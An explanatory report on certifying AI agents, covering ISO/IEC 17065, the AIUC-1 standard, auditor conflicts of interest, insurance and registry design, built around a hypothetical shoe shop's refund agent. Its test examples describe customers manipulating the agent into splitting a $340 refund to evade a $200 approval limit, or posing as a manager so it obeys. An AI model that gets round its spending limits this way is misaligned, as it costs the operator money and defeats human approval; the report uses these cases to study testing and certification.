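# Certification of AI agents: public registries, all-or-nothing rules and re-testing of live systems

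## What does it mean to certify an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. A shop's chatbot that explains the returns policy only produces text, but it becomes an agent once the shop lets it look up orders and issue refunds. Its mistakes can then cost the shop money. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, also highlights the capacity for autonomous action on real-world systems.

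Buyers, insurers and regulators often have to decide whether to rely on an AI agent that they cannot test themselves. Under a certification scheme, an independent body checks the agent and the company that operates it against a published standard. If both pass, the body issues a certificate that outsiders can look up. Certifiers worked this way with manufactured goods long before AI agents were sold, and much of the vocabulary comes from product certification.

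### The vocabulary

A *requirement* is one thing that the agent or its operator must achieve to meet the standard. The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO, 2020), which supplies most of the field's terms, defines it more loosely as any stated need or expectation, detailed or general. "Safe to use" would qualify, though two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a given agent meets it. ISO (2025), a proposed revision of the organisation's guidelines for certification schemes, recommends writing requirements as outcomes, with limits and tolerances where possible, in wording that different certifiers would apply in the same way. An example is "No more than $200 refunded on an order without a staff member's approval."

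A *control* is a specific safeguard the operator uses to meet a requirement, or a specific test the certifier uses to check that the requirement is met. An instruction telling the agent never to spend more than $200 is a control, and so is a payment system that rejects larger sums. These two differ a good deal in strength, and an operator can have a control in place and still not meet the requirement. A *nonconformity* is a finding, from an audit or a test, that the agent or operator does not meet a requirement. The *scope* of a certificate is the exact agent, version, tools, data and uses it covers.

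Whether a check counts as certification depends on who does it. An operator that examines its own agent and states that it meets the standard has made a self-assessment, which ISO calls a declaration. This is still true if the operator hires a consultant to do the work on its behalf and under its control. *Certification* requires a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user. The third party formally decides that a defined system meets the standard and issues a statement saying so, though the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. *Accreditation* is a check on the certifier, in which an accreditation body confirms that the certifier is competent and impartial. It is not compulsory, and ISO warns on its website against assuming that a certifier without it is disreputable.

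An auditor's attestation report differs from a certificate, although the terms can overlap. ISO uses *attestation* for any formal statement of conformity, including certification, while American accountants use it for a type of engagement. In a SOC 2 report, for example, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider, has over its customers' data. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. Pawlicki says it gives as much assurance as an audit of financial statements. But one engagement may cover only security while another also covers privacy, confidentiality, availability and processing integrity, so a badge would wrongly suggest that every company with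 a report had gone through the same checks. Customers have to read the report to find out which controls the accountant tested and what the results were. A certificate can spare them most of that reading if everyone who holds one has met the same requirements and its scope is clear.

### A refund agent, from application to renewal

Suppose an online shoe shop runs a customer-service agent on a language model that it rents from an AI company. The shop gives the agent written instructions and three tools: one to look up orders, one to pay refunds and one to hand a conversation to a member of staff. The agent reads customers' messages and can refund up to $200 per order by itself, but it must hand over the conversation for anything more. The shop wants the agent certified against a standard with 40 mandatory requirements.

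Certifying an AI agent would follow the steps in ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024 and now lists it for revision (ISO, 2012). The US Department of Agriculture reproduces the standard's clauses in a checklist for certifiers (USDA, 2019).

In its application the shop names the agent, the standard and any outsourced processes that could affect the result, of which the rented model is probably the most important. The certifier then agrees with the shop on what the requirements mean and fixes the scope before any testing starts. It must turn the job down if it lacks the competence to do it. Schellman, a firm that audits agents against a standard called AIUC-1, suggests that a company with many agents start with the riskiest ones. The shoe shop has only one agent, and the scope is this version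 of it, on this version of the model, with these instructions and these three tools, handling refund requests in English.

Next the certifier collects evidence. It reads the agent's instructions, the permissions on the refund tool, logs of past conversations and the shop's procedure for dealing with a wrong payment. It may use test results from before the application, but only if it takes responsibility for them and is satisfied with whoever produced them.

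The certifier's staff then test the agent with *probes*, which are inputs or tasks that show how it behaves. For the requirement on large refunds, they write 200 conversations in which a customer tries to get more than $200 without a staff member's approval. In 195 of them, the agent hands the request to a staff member or declines it. In the other five, the customer asks for a $340 refund in two halves, and the agent pays $170 twice. The refund tool allows this because it checks each payment separately, and each is under its limit. The agent fails this requirement and passes the other 39.

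The certifier must tell the shop about every nonconformity and, if the shop wants to continue, which further tests would show that it has fixed the fault. The certifier must not design the fix, because ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from offering consultancy to their clients. The shop's engineers change the refund tool so that it adds up all payments on an order and blocks any that would take the total past $200. They also add a sentence about split refunds to the agent's instructions.

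For the re-test, the certifier repeats the five conversations that went wrong and adds new ones on the same theme. Statistics determine how many clean runs it needs. The standard calls for additional tests to check the correction, but lets the scheme decide whether to repeat the 39 tests that the agent passed before the shop changed it. If nobody repeats them, the certifier could miss a fault that the correction introduced. For instance, the new sentence in the instructions might make the agent refuse a customer who is entitled to two small refunds on one order.

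The people who review the test results and decide whether to certify the agent must not have taken part in the testing, though one person may do both jobs. If the certifier refuses certification, it must tell the shop why, and the shop can resume the process from the evaluation stage. If it grants certification, it issues a document with the shop's name, the date, the scope and any expiry date. It also records the agent, the standard and the shop in its directory. The scheme determines how much of this information is public, but the certifier must at least confirm whether a given certificate is valid to anyone who asks.

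After that the certifier carries out *surveillance*, meaning checks while the certificate is in force. It must do so periodically if the shop continues to display a certification mark. The shop must report without delay any change that may affect its ability to meet the requirements. If a check a few months later finds the agent splitting refunds again, the certifier could keep the certificate in force on conditions, such as more frequent checks, or narrow its scope. It could also suspend all or part of the certificate until the shop repairs the agent, or withdraw the certificate. If it suspends or withdraws the certificate, the certifier must correct the public record so that nobody mistakes the agent for a certified one. If nothing goes wrong and the certificate has an expiry date, the shop applies for renewal and the assessment starts over.

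### Why product certification fits agents badly

Nothing in these rules excludes software. The difficulty is the assumption that products will keep performing as the tested samples did, which suits manufactured goods. In the simplest type of scheme in the ISO draft, the certifier tests one or more samples and certifies the product type, with no surveillance afterwards. The manufacturer may then use that certificate as a basis for declaring that later items conform. This is reasonable for a kettle, because the factory makes every kettle to the same design, and one that boils water today will very probably do so tomorrow.

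An agent may respond differently to the same message each time. A language model usually produces text by drawing each next fragment of a word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so one customer who asks for a split refund may be refused and the next may get it. Operators can turn the randomness down, but small differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change the choice between closely ranked candidates. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a proposal for certifying updates to AI models, measures how much a model's output varies because of numerical effects alone and checks every claim about an update against that baseline. One pass on one probe is therefore weak evidence about the refund agent, and the five failures among 200 conversations might have been three or eight on another day.

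An agent's risks also depend on the tools around the model. If the shop raised the limit in the refund tool to $2,000, the model would be the same, but each time it was fooled could cost ten times as much. If the shop connected a tool for changing customers' addresses, a fraudster could ask for an address change, which none of the 200 conversations covered. A buyer would therefore learn rather little about the agent from a certificate for the model alone. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of agents that act inside people's online accounts, proposes tying certification to the arrangements around the agent: explicit authorisation by the account holder, the power to revoke it, records that an auditor can check, and limits on the data the agent takes. Under this proposal, a platform could not turn a certified agent away merely for being automated, but could still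 shut out an uncertified one.

Certification is harder because the shop does not control the model its agent uses. An AI company that rents out a model can change the version behind a product name, or the filters around it, even if the shop changes nothing. A duty to report changes is of little use when the shop does not know about them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a strict rule that ties each certificate to one version of the agent's code, one version of the model and one version of the ontology (the formal description of the business in which the agent works). A change to any of them voids the certificate. This rule catches an unannounced change of model only if somebody can detect it, and a shop that altered its agent's code every week would need a new certificate every week.

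The ISO draft does allow for better answers. It gives possible significant change over time as a reason for surveillance, and mentions continuous automated monitoring as one way to do it. Under the draft, a scheme can also include rules on how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment, but whoever runs the scheme decides what those rules should be for an agent.

### One thing a certificate could assert

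A certificate can cover something narrower than an agent's general safety. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an *autonomy certificate*, which would set a maximum on how independently of its user an agent may operate. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user plans and the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user and agent share the work, and at level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user for preferences and expertise. A level 4 agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs something such as a password or approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

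To get a certificate, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the case. The certificate would hold for a particular model, set of prompts, tools and working environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change was minor.

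The refund agent is hard to place on this scale. It looks like level 4, since it needs approval for large refunds. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and here that is the customer, who would gladly approve any refund. The approval that protects the shop comes from its staff, who have no obvious place in the five levels. The proposed test also has a weakness. The evaluator first runs the agent's tasks with no user involvement, then adds more until the agent's success rate clears a threshold, and assigns the level based on the involvement it needed. An agent that never asked for help and often failed would miss level 5 because of its failures, not because it relied on the user. Still, a buyer would know what the certifier had looked for, which isn't true of a general badge. A level 4 certificate would not cover whether the $150 refunds go to the right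 people, and nobody reading it would have reason to think it did.

Anyone designing a certification scheme for agents like the shoe shop's has three choices to make. The first is what a public registry should show while the agent has passed 39 requirements and failed one, given that the directory in ISO/IEC 17065 is for certified products only. The second is whether that one failure should block the certificate. The certifier may issue it only when the shop has fulfilled the certification requirements, but a scheme could define these as passing every item on the list (an all-or-nothing rule) or as reaching a high enough average. The third concerns re-testing a live agent after a fix and how much weight to give a clean result, because the fault may be gone or the new probes may have missed it.

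## How do today's certification schemes for AI agents work?

The scheme closest to what the shoe shop needs is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with its own tests, auditors and certificate. It is published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the founders planned from the start to offer a standard, audits against it and liability insurance for agents. Co-founder Rune Kvist had been an early employee of the AI company Anthropic, and co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kvist compared the plan to crash testing, where independent bodies, rather than Toyota itself, test the cars.

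Security executives from large companies help shape the standard. Roughly 100 of them were meeting every six weeks in early 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. By August the group had more than 250 members.

According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC-1 was the only published standard for agents in mid-2026 that included both independent certification and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave). Mindgard sells that kind of testing. Much of the public information about AIUC-1 comes from companies with a similar stake in it, either as auditors who charge for the work or as vendors who hold the certificate.

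### Six domains and a changing list of requirements

AIUC-1 sorts its requirements into six domains. The table draws on *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Sigman works for the audit firm Schellman, and Fin is a certified vendor of customer-service agents. The right-hand column applies each domain to the shoe shop.

| Domain | What it covers | What could go wrong at the shoe shop |
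|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Use and storage of customers' data, leaks from one customer to another, exposed intellectual property | The agent gives one customer another's home address |
| Security | Messages written to make the agent ignore its instructions, weak access controls, unauthorised actions | A customer poses as the shop's manager and the agent obeys |
| Safety | Harmful or out-of-scope answers, human review of flagged answers | The agent diagnoses a customer's foot pain |
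| Reliability | Invented answers, tool calls that exceed what the agent is meant to do | The agent pays $170 twice on one order |
| Accountability | Named owners, approvals, plans for failures, logs, checks on suppliers | Nobody is responsible for correcting a wrong payment |
| Society | Help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A visitor uses the refund chat to write malicious code |

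In mid-2026 the standard had 51 requirements and 130 controls, about half of them mandatory. The unofficial index in Adversis' *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles* also lists 51 requirements. The mandatory ones are not spread evenly. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, noted in its walk-through of the standard that all seven of the original requirements on data and privacy were mandatory.

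Any such count soon goes out of date because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. AIUC had scheduled another revision for 15 October. Quarterly revision lets the standard keep up with new kinds of attack, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version each auditor used.

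### From first assessment to certificate

Suppose the shoe shop applies. Sigman describes four steps after the scope is settled, which together take most organisations four to eight weeks.

AIUC's staff first compare the shop's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard to find gaps. They then help the shop close them, which may involve rewriting policies, changing how staff work and building missing technical safeguards. Next, AIUC tests the agent in production, with probes for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and attacks hidden in messages. Finally, an independent auditor carries out the full audit, weighing the evidence and determining whether the agent and its operator conform to the standard.

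The auditor's part is mainly to examine how the shop runs and protects its agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British certifier's role as an audit of operational controls, covering governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that also audits against AIUC-1, says an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well. An auditor who read the refund tool's code might well notice that it checks each payment separately, but one who read only the refund policy would not.

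Accounts differ on who runs the tests. Mindgard says the accredited auditor does, but Sigman, whose firm is one of those auditors, says AIUC does. The security executive Lenny Zeltser says the same as Sigman in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and BSI's description of its own limited role fits their account better. AIUC issues the certificate, and according to Fin nobody else can. The shop would receive the certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website.

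The number of tests varies a lot. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports more than 5,000 simulations, based on documented failures of real AI systems. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports a little over 900 tests for one of its own agents. Mindgard explains that the larger figure includes many variants of the same attack, such as one malicious instruction typed by a user, hidden in a document or translated into another language. The shoe shop's insurer therefore learns very little about refunds from a total of 5,000, because the number of tests involving the refund tool might be 300 or might be three.

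The second of Sigman's steps seems to conflict with the ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17065. The shoe shop's case shows the reason for that ban. If AIUC's staff had advised the shop to cap each payment at $200, a later test that exposed split refunds would also expose their bad advice. Sigman presents this help as a convenience for the client, and it probably is, but it also means that AIUC judges work it took part in.

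### Does one failed control block the certificate?

The word "mandatory" suggests that an agent must pass every mandatory control. Kvist's description suggests this too, but doesn't settle it. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC scores an agent's compliance through its tests, then issues a pass-fail certificate, and the score also helps set the terms of the insurance. The rule for turning a score into a pass is missing. If an agent must meet every mandatory control, the score affects only the insurance, but if a high enough score is sufficient, the refund agent could be certified while it was still splitting refunds.

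Neither Sigman nor Fin says which rule applies. In Fin's outline of the process, the vendor fixes gaps during evidence collection and mitigates any vulnerabilities that the tests expose before the final report. This makes an outright refusal unlikely, since a vendor can keep repairing its agent until it passes. But "mitigated" is imprecise when a system behaves differently from one run to the next. An agent that fell for split refunds five times in 200 runs before the repair and once in 200 afterwards has improved. Whether it has met the requirement depends on a threshold, and neither account gives one.

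The rules after certification are no clearer. A certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Fin says only that the tests must take place. Mindgard says that the company must pass them and that a failure would put the certificate at risk, but that AIUC has published no repair procedure or grace period. Mindgard also says AIUC has yet to explain how it handles partial certification, and advises companies to ask their auditor.

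If the refund agent failed its test in the third month, the shop could not tell from these accounts whether it had a week, a full quarter or no time at all to repair the agent. An insurer would be worse off, because it might not hear about the failure. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC could easily adopt the responses that ISO/IEC 17065 gives certifiers, which range from extra checks to withdrawing the certificate.

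### Certifying the organisation instead

Most of the other certificates that AI companies display concern the company rather than the agent. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation uses AI. To certify the shoe shop, an auditor would check, for example, whether it assesses the risks of its AI, puts someone in charge of them and acts on what goes wrong.

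The shop could do all of this well and still have an agent that pays $170 twice. According to Sensiba, which audits against both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. The management system would matter afterwards, because a shop with a working complaints procedure might notice the duplicate payments within days rather than in the annual accounts.

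ISO/IEC 42001 has clearly better oversight of its auditors than AIUC-1, because national accreditation bodies check the certifiers and have no stake in how many certificates those certifiers sell. BSI holds accreditations from three of these bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The American body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. AIUC itself decides who may audit AIUC-1, and no outside body reviews those decisions. AIUC does check the auditors, however. Sensiba held only provisional status while it went through a witness audit, in which the accreditor watches the auditor at work, and it announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

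Sigman treats the two standards as complementary and suggests that a company start with ISO/IEC 42001 if its governance is mature, or with AIUC-1 if its technical safeguards are stronger. Zeltser wants buyers to look for both. This seems right for a company with many agents, because a certificate for one agent doesn't show how the company will handle the next. For a shop with a single refund agent, the test of that agent matters more.

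The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that helped to develop AIUC-1, runs a third scheme called STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company assesses itself and publishes the answers in the alliance's registry. At Level 2, an outside certifier does the assessment, which builds on ISO/IEC 42001 and so is also mainly about the organisation. Only Level 2 involves certification in the sense used here, but both levels carry the STAR name and a hurried buyer could confuse them. In March 2026 the alliance issued a draft scheme specifically for agents.

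### Who holds a certificate

The earliest prominent case was ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents. In February 2026 it became the first company to obtain an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, received a certificate on 6 May after an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). KPMG announced on 27 August that its agent aIQ Capture had passed, and named the legal AI company Harvey, the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, and Fin as other certificate holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting-software company, was certified on 18 November.

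Almost every one of these companies described itself as the first of its kind to get the certificate, such as the first audit platform, the first Big Four accounting firm or the first "agentic financial operations platform". These announcements show that vendors see commercial value in the certificate. But they can't be used to judge how hard it is to get, because a company that tried and gave up would have no reason to issue a press release.

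They also vary in how much they reveal about their scope. KPMG's certificate covers one named system, which interviews the firm's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work, CFO Dive reported. A KPMG spokesperson told the outlet that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. The ElevenLabs case is harder to interpret because the company says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, which customers use for support, sales, scheduling and other work. An agent that books haircuts and one that chases unpaid bills may share the platform, but they have different instructions and probably different tools. Testing can establish that the platform blocks certain attacks by default, but not much about a tool that a customer recently connected.

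The pool of auditors is also growing. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind alongside it. On 19 October 2026, the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, announced a partnership with AIUC. The partners call their joint product the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, says the product is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

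The partnership gives AIUC-1 a large network of potential auditors and an older institution's reputation. It also pairs a certificate with a report that customers still have to read. If AIUC still tests the agents and issues the certificates, the accountants' independence rules will apply to only part of the result.

### The vendor chooses the scope and the auditor

Zeltser first criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one, which of its agents to put forward, and which tools and data to include. A vendor with ten agents could certify the safest and put the badge on its home page. Schellman advises companies to start with the riskiest agent, but they don't have to. Zeltser tells buyers to be wary of a scope described only as "the agent", because such a vague certificate usually won't cover what they use.

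Whoever sets the scope of a test decides which failures the tester can find, and the shoe shop might set it narrowly without meaning to deceive anyone. It might leave out the tool that hands conversations to staff because that tool cannot spend money. But a customer who learned to trigger handovers could flood the staff with requests until someone approved a refund without reading the request.

The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a strict firm may lose clients to one that promises to be quick. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and sees no reason why AIUC-1 auditors would be immune. The damage is somewhat limited because a lenient auditor could approve a weak refund policy but could not change the results of tests run by AIUC. Zeltser is therefore most concerned about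 the safety and society domains, where some controls depend on judgment and a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone.

### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers this the most serious criticism.

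As author of the standard, AIUC gains if many vendors can meet it, because each one is a customer. As tester and issuer, it loses or delays a sale whenever an agent fails. It also sells insurance, which gives it another reason to get vendors through the process, since a vendor without a certificate is a poor prospect for a policy. None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard reports such a case.

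The companies that AIUC certifies also have some influence over the rules. KPMG announced its certificate and its entry into the AIUC-1 consortium in the same press release, in which Dattani spoke of a possible "broader assurance relationship". A firm that runs agents can contribute useful knowledge to a standard for them, but it also has an interest in what the next quarterly revision will require of its own agents.

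Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which helped inflate the ratings. The comparison fits how certification is paid for, but it is weaker beyond that because the rating agencies, unlike AIUC, did not sell insurance on what they rated. AIUC's founders base their defence on this difference. They argue that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so it cannot afford to certify bad ones.

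### Who pays when a certified agent fails?

That defence works only if AIUC loses a lot of money when an insured agent goes wrong. The available accounts indicate that most of the loss falls on someone else. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets. ElevenLabs says that "leading insurers" offer its policy. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the cover, sets the price and signs up customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one such partner.

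For this work AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums, and may earn another when claims are low. This changes the incentive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shoe shop pays $20,000 a year for its policy, and AIUC keeps $3,000 of that, plus another $1,000 if claims stay low. If the agent then leaks customers' data and the claim comes to $500,000, the insurer pays it. AIUC loses its $1,000 bonus, and the $3,000 in later years if the shop does not renew, but it has already collected a fee for the certificate.

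AIUC would probably answer that this leaves out its largest exposure. If claims on certified agents were consistently bad, the insurers could drop AIUC. It would then lose its insurance business, and companies would lose much of their reason to get certified. That threat is real, but the discipline comes from the insurers, who need to see the test results, compare them with claims and be willing to end the partnership. AIUC's own losses play a small part. The terms of the commission and the insurers' rights to inspect the tests would show how small.

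The discipline is also slow and incomplete, whoever bears the loss. Kvist told TBPN that AIUC expects to lose money at first while it gathers data on how agents fail. During that time, a bad year for claims could mean that certification was lax or that everyone had mispriced a new risk. Insurance is optional for certified companies, so an agent can fail without producing any claim. Even a customer that buys insurance, like ElevenLabs, covers only its three to five main concerns. If the shoe shop insured against data leaks and wrong advice but not against overpaid refunds, it would lose money on the split refunds and its insurer would never see a claim for them.

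Kvist's broader argument holds despite much of this. Insurers can charge less for agents that pass, much as they charge drivers less for cars with airbags, and can require specific safeguards before they offer cover. That gives vendors a reason to improve their agents whether or not AIUC bears the losses, but it isn't a reason to trust AIUC's tests in particular. The tests would be easier to trust if the insurer that pays the claims also chose the tester.

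### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

Governments have started to look at the quality of private checks on AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to support a high-quality market for these checks. Two stronger ideas in the American debate are to have a state license the bodies that verify AI systems and to have it require companies that deploy AI to carry insurance.

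An early version of SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A licensing law could also provide independent oversight of AIUC-1, for which AIUC can accredit its own auditors. A public authority could require the tester and the insurance seller to be separate companies, compare the pass rates of different verifiers, and revoke the licence of a verifier that passed everyone.

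Licensing would not change who pays the verifier. With five licensed firms to choose from, the shoe shop could still pick the most lenient one, and it would be up to the state to notice. If a certificate also protects its holder in court, a careless verifier both misleads buyers and makes it harder for people who are harmed to recover their losses.

Compulsory insurance gives the decision to a company that has to pay for mistakes. An insurer that had to cover the refund agent would want to know about split refunds, and could send its own tester. But too few insurers might take part. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers'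 requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively forbidden from doing anything they can't insure. If a state made cover compulsory in that market, the few companies still selling it would decide which agents could operate. AIUC, which sells both a standard and a policy, would be among the main beneficiaries.

Very large losses are a separate problem, because no private insurer could pay for them. Kvist's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators carry private insurance up to a limit and a further arrangement backed by law covers damage beyond it. Kvist expects something similar for AI, with the government as insurer of last resort and investors taking on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds. Such a limit makes cover affordable, but an insurer whose liability stops at $500 million has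 no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

Whether an insurer or a licensed verifier is the better choice depends on how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. Wrong refunds are frequent and small, so an insurer would see a pattern in the claims within months and could raise the price or demand a repair. An agent that might help someone attack a power grid may produce no claims until a disastrous one, so a licensed verifier with the power to refuse certification would be more useful. A state could require both, provided that it did not let the same company verify an agent and insure it.

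## What should a public registry show about a partly audited agent?

An insurer can refuse to cover the shoe shop until it sees the refund agent's test results. Other people who rely on the agent have less leverage. They can look it up in the certifier's *public registry*, an open, searchable list of systems and their certification status, but it shows only what the certifier chose to include. The directory in ISO/IEC 17065 is for certified products, so an agent halfway through its audit need not appear in it.

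Suppose the certifier has assessed the refund agent on 34 of the 40 requirements so far, and the agent has met all but the one on large refunds. The certifier could leave the agent out of the registry, list it as "in progress" or publish a *partial audit status*, which is an entry showing which requirements an uncertified agent has passed, which it has failed and which are still unassessed.

### The fields of a useful entry

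Buyers need to be able to check the claims in an agent's registry entry, and a claim like "our agent is safe" is too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that whoever makes a claim must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy the agent should follow, including its version; the actions and period the claim covers; the records that would settle it and who writes them; and the rule for reaching a verdict.

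The first fields in a registry entry should identify what the auditor examined, with separate versions for the agent, the rented model, the tools and the safeguards. Zhao analyses the common claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To check it, an auditor would compare identifiers from the running system with the documentation for the model, the tools and each safeguard. The entry also needs the scope and the version of the standard.

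Each requirement needs its own result, which may be "passed", "failed", "not assessed" or "not applicable". "Not assessed" means nobody has checked the requirement yet. "Not applicable" means the requirement doesn't concern this agent, as with a rule about voice calls for an agent that only reads text. If a certifier used one label for both, a vendor could present an untested requirement as an irrelevant one. To prevent this, the certifier should use separate labels and give a reason whenever it marks a requirement as not applicable.

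Zhao suggests a fifth result, "undecidable", for cases in which an auditor looked but a necessary record was missing. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log names no approval, and the server that records approvals lost its log for that hour in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. If the certifier found a similar gap in the shoe shop's records, it would be untrue to record the result as "not assessed" and unfair to record it as "failed".

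The registry should show the type of evidence next to each result, because an agent's configuration shows what it could do, and only the record of a finished run shows what it did. The refund tool's settings would show that no single payment can exceed $200, but only the payment records would show two payments of $170 on one order. The registry should also show who kept the record. An auditor who has only the agent's own log cannot find a refund that the agent failed to log, but the payment processor's records would include it.

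When a rule has no exceptions, passing an agent takes more evidence than failing it. One genuine unapproved refund of $340 contradicts the claim that the agent never pays more than $200 without approval, even if half the logs are missing. To support the claim from operating records, the auditor must establish that the records include every refund and that every refund complied.

Such records should become more common in Europe, because Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. A refund agent probably falls outside both lists. Even for systems the lists cover, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so certifiers who want comparable entries will have to agree on that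 themselves.

The remaining fields list the date of each test, the certificate's expiry date, any open nonconformities, and a history of status changes. Without the history, a buyer couldn't distinguish an agent that passed in its first week from one that failed three times before passing.

### The refund agent's entry

With invented dates and version numbers, the refund agent's entry on 20 November 2026 might look like this.

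| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | **Not certified.** Audit in progress since 5 October 2026 |
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2, on the September 2026 version of the rented model |
| Scope | Refund requests in English, with tools to look up orders, pay refunds and hand over to staff |
| Standard | Version 2.1, with 40 mandatory requirements |
| Results | 33 passed, 1 failed, 6 not assessed, 0 not applicable |
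| Open nonconformity | Refund limit. The shop reports a fix in version 3.3, which nobody has re-tested |
| Certificate expiry | No certificate |
| Audit deadline | 5 April 2027 |
| Status history | 5 October: audit began. 2 November: agent failed the refund limit. 12 November: shop reported a fix |

Below this, the certifier would add a line for each requirement. Five of the 40 are enough to show the format.

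| Requirement | Result | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than $200 refunded on an order without a staff member's approval | Failed | Test: over the limit in 5 of 200 conversations | 2 November |
| Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order | Passed | Configuration of the refund tool, and a test | 3 November |
| The shop has a log of every refund | Passed | Operating records: September's log compared with the payment processor's | 19 October |
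| A named employee corrects wrong payments | Passed | Document: refund procedure | 12 October |
| No customer sees another customer's details | Not assessed | None yet | None |

Suppose a sportswear chain is considering this agent for its own shops. If the agent's badge read "audit in progress", the chain would learn only that the shop had applied. An agent that had failed 30 requirements could carry the same badge. A badge for a finished certificate would be better, but it could still mislead the chain if the chain planned to connect the agent to its loyalty points, which are outside the certificate's scope.

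A percentage looks more precise and might mislead the chain even more. The shop could truthfully advertise a score of 97 per cent, because the agent has passed 33 of the 34 requirements assessed so far. Measured against all 40 requirements, its score is 82.5 per cent, the same as a rival agent that passed 33 and failed seven. Neither figure shows that the one failure involves money, or that nobody has checked whether the agent reveals customers' addresses.

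With the full entry, the chain could sensibly wait for the re-test, or buy the agent now and send every refund to a member of staff until then. It would also see that the fix created a new version, so even the 33 passes belong to an agent the shop no longer runs. The entry starts with "Not certified" rather than the number of passes because a hurried buyer may read only the first of its 40 lines.

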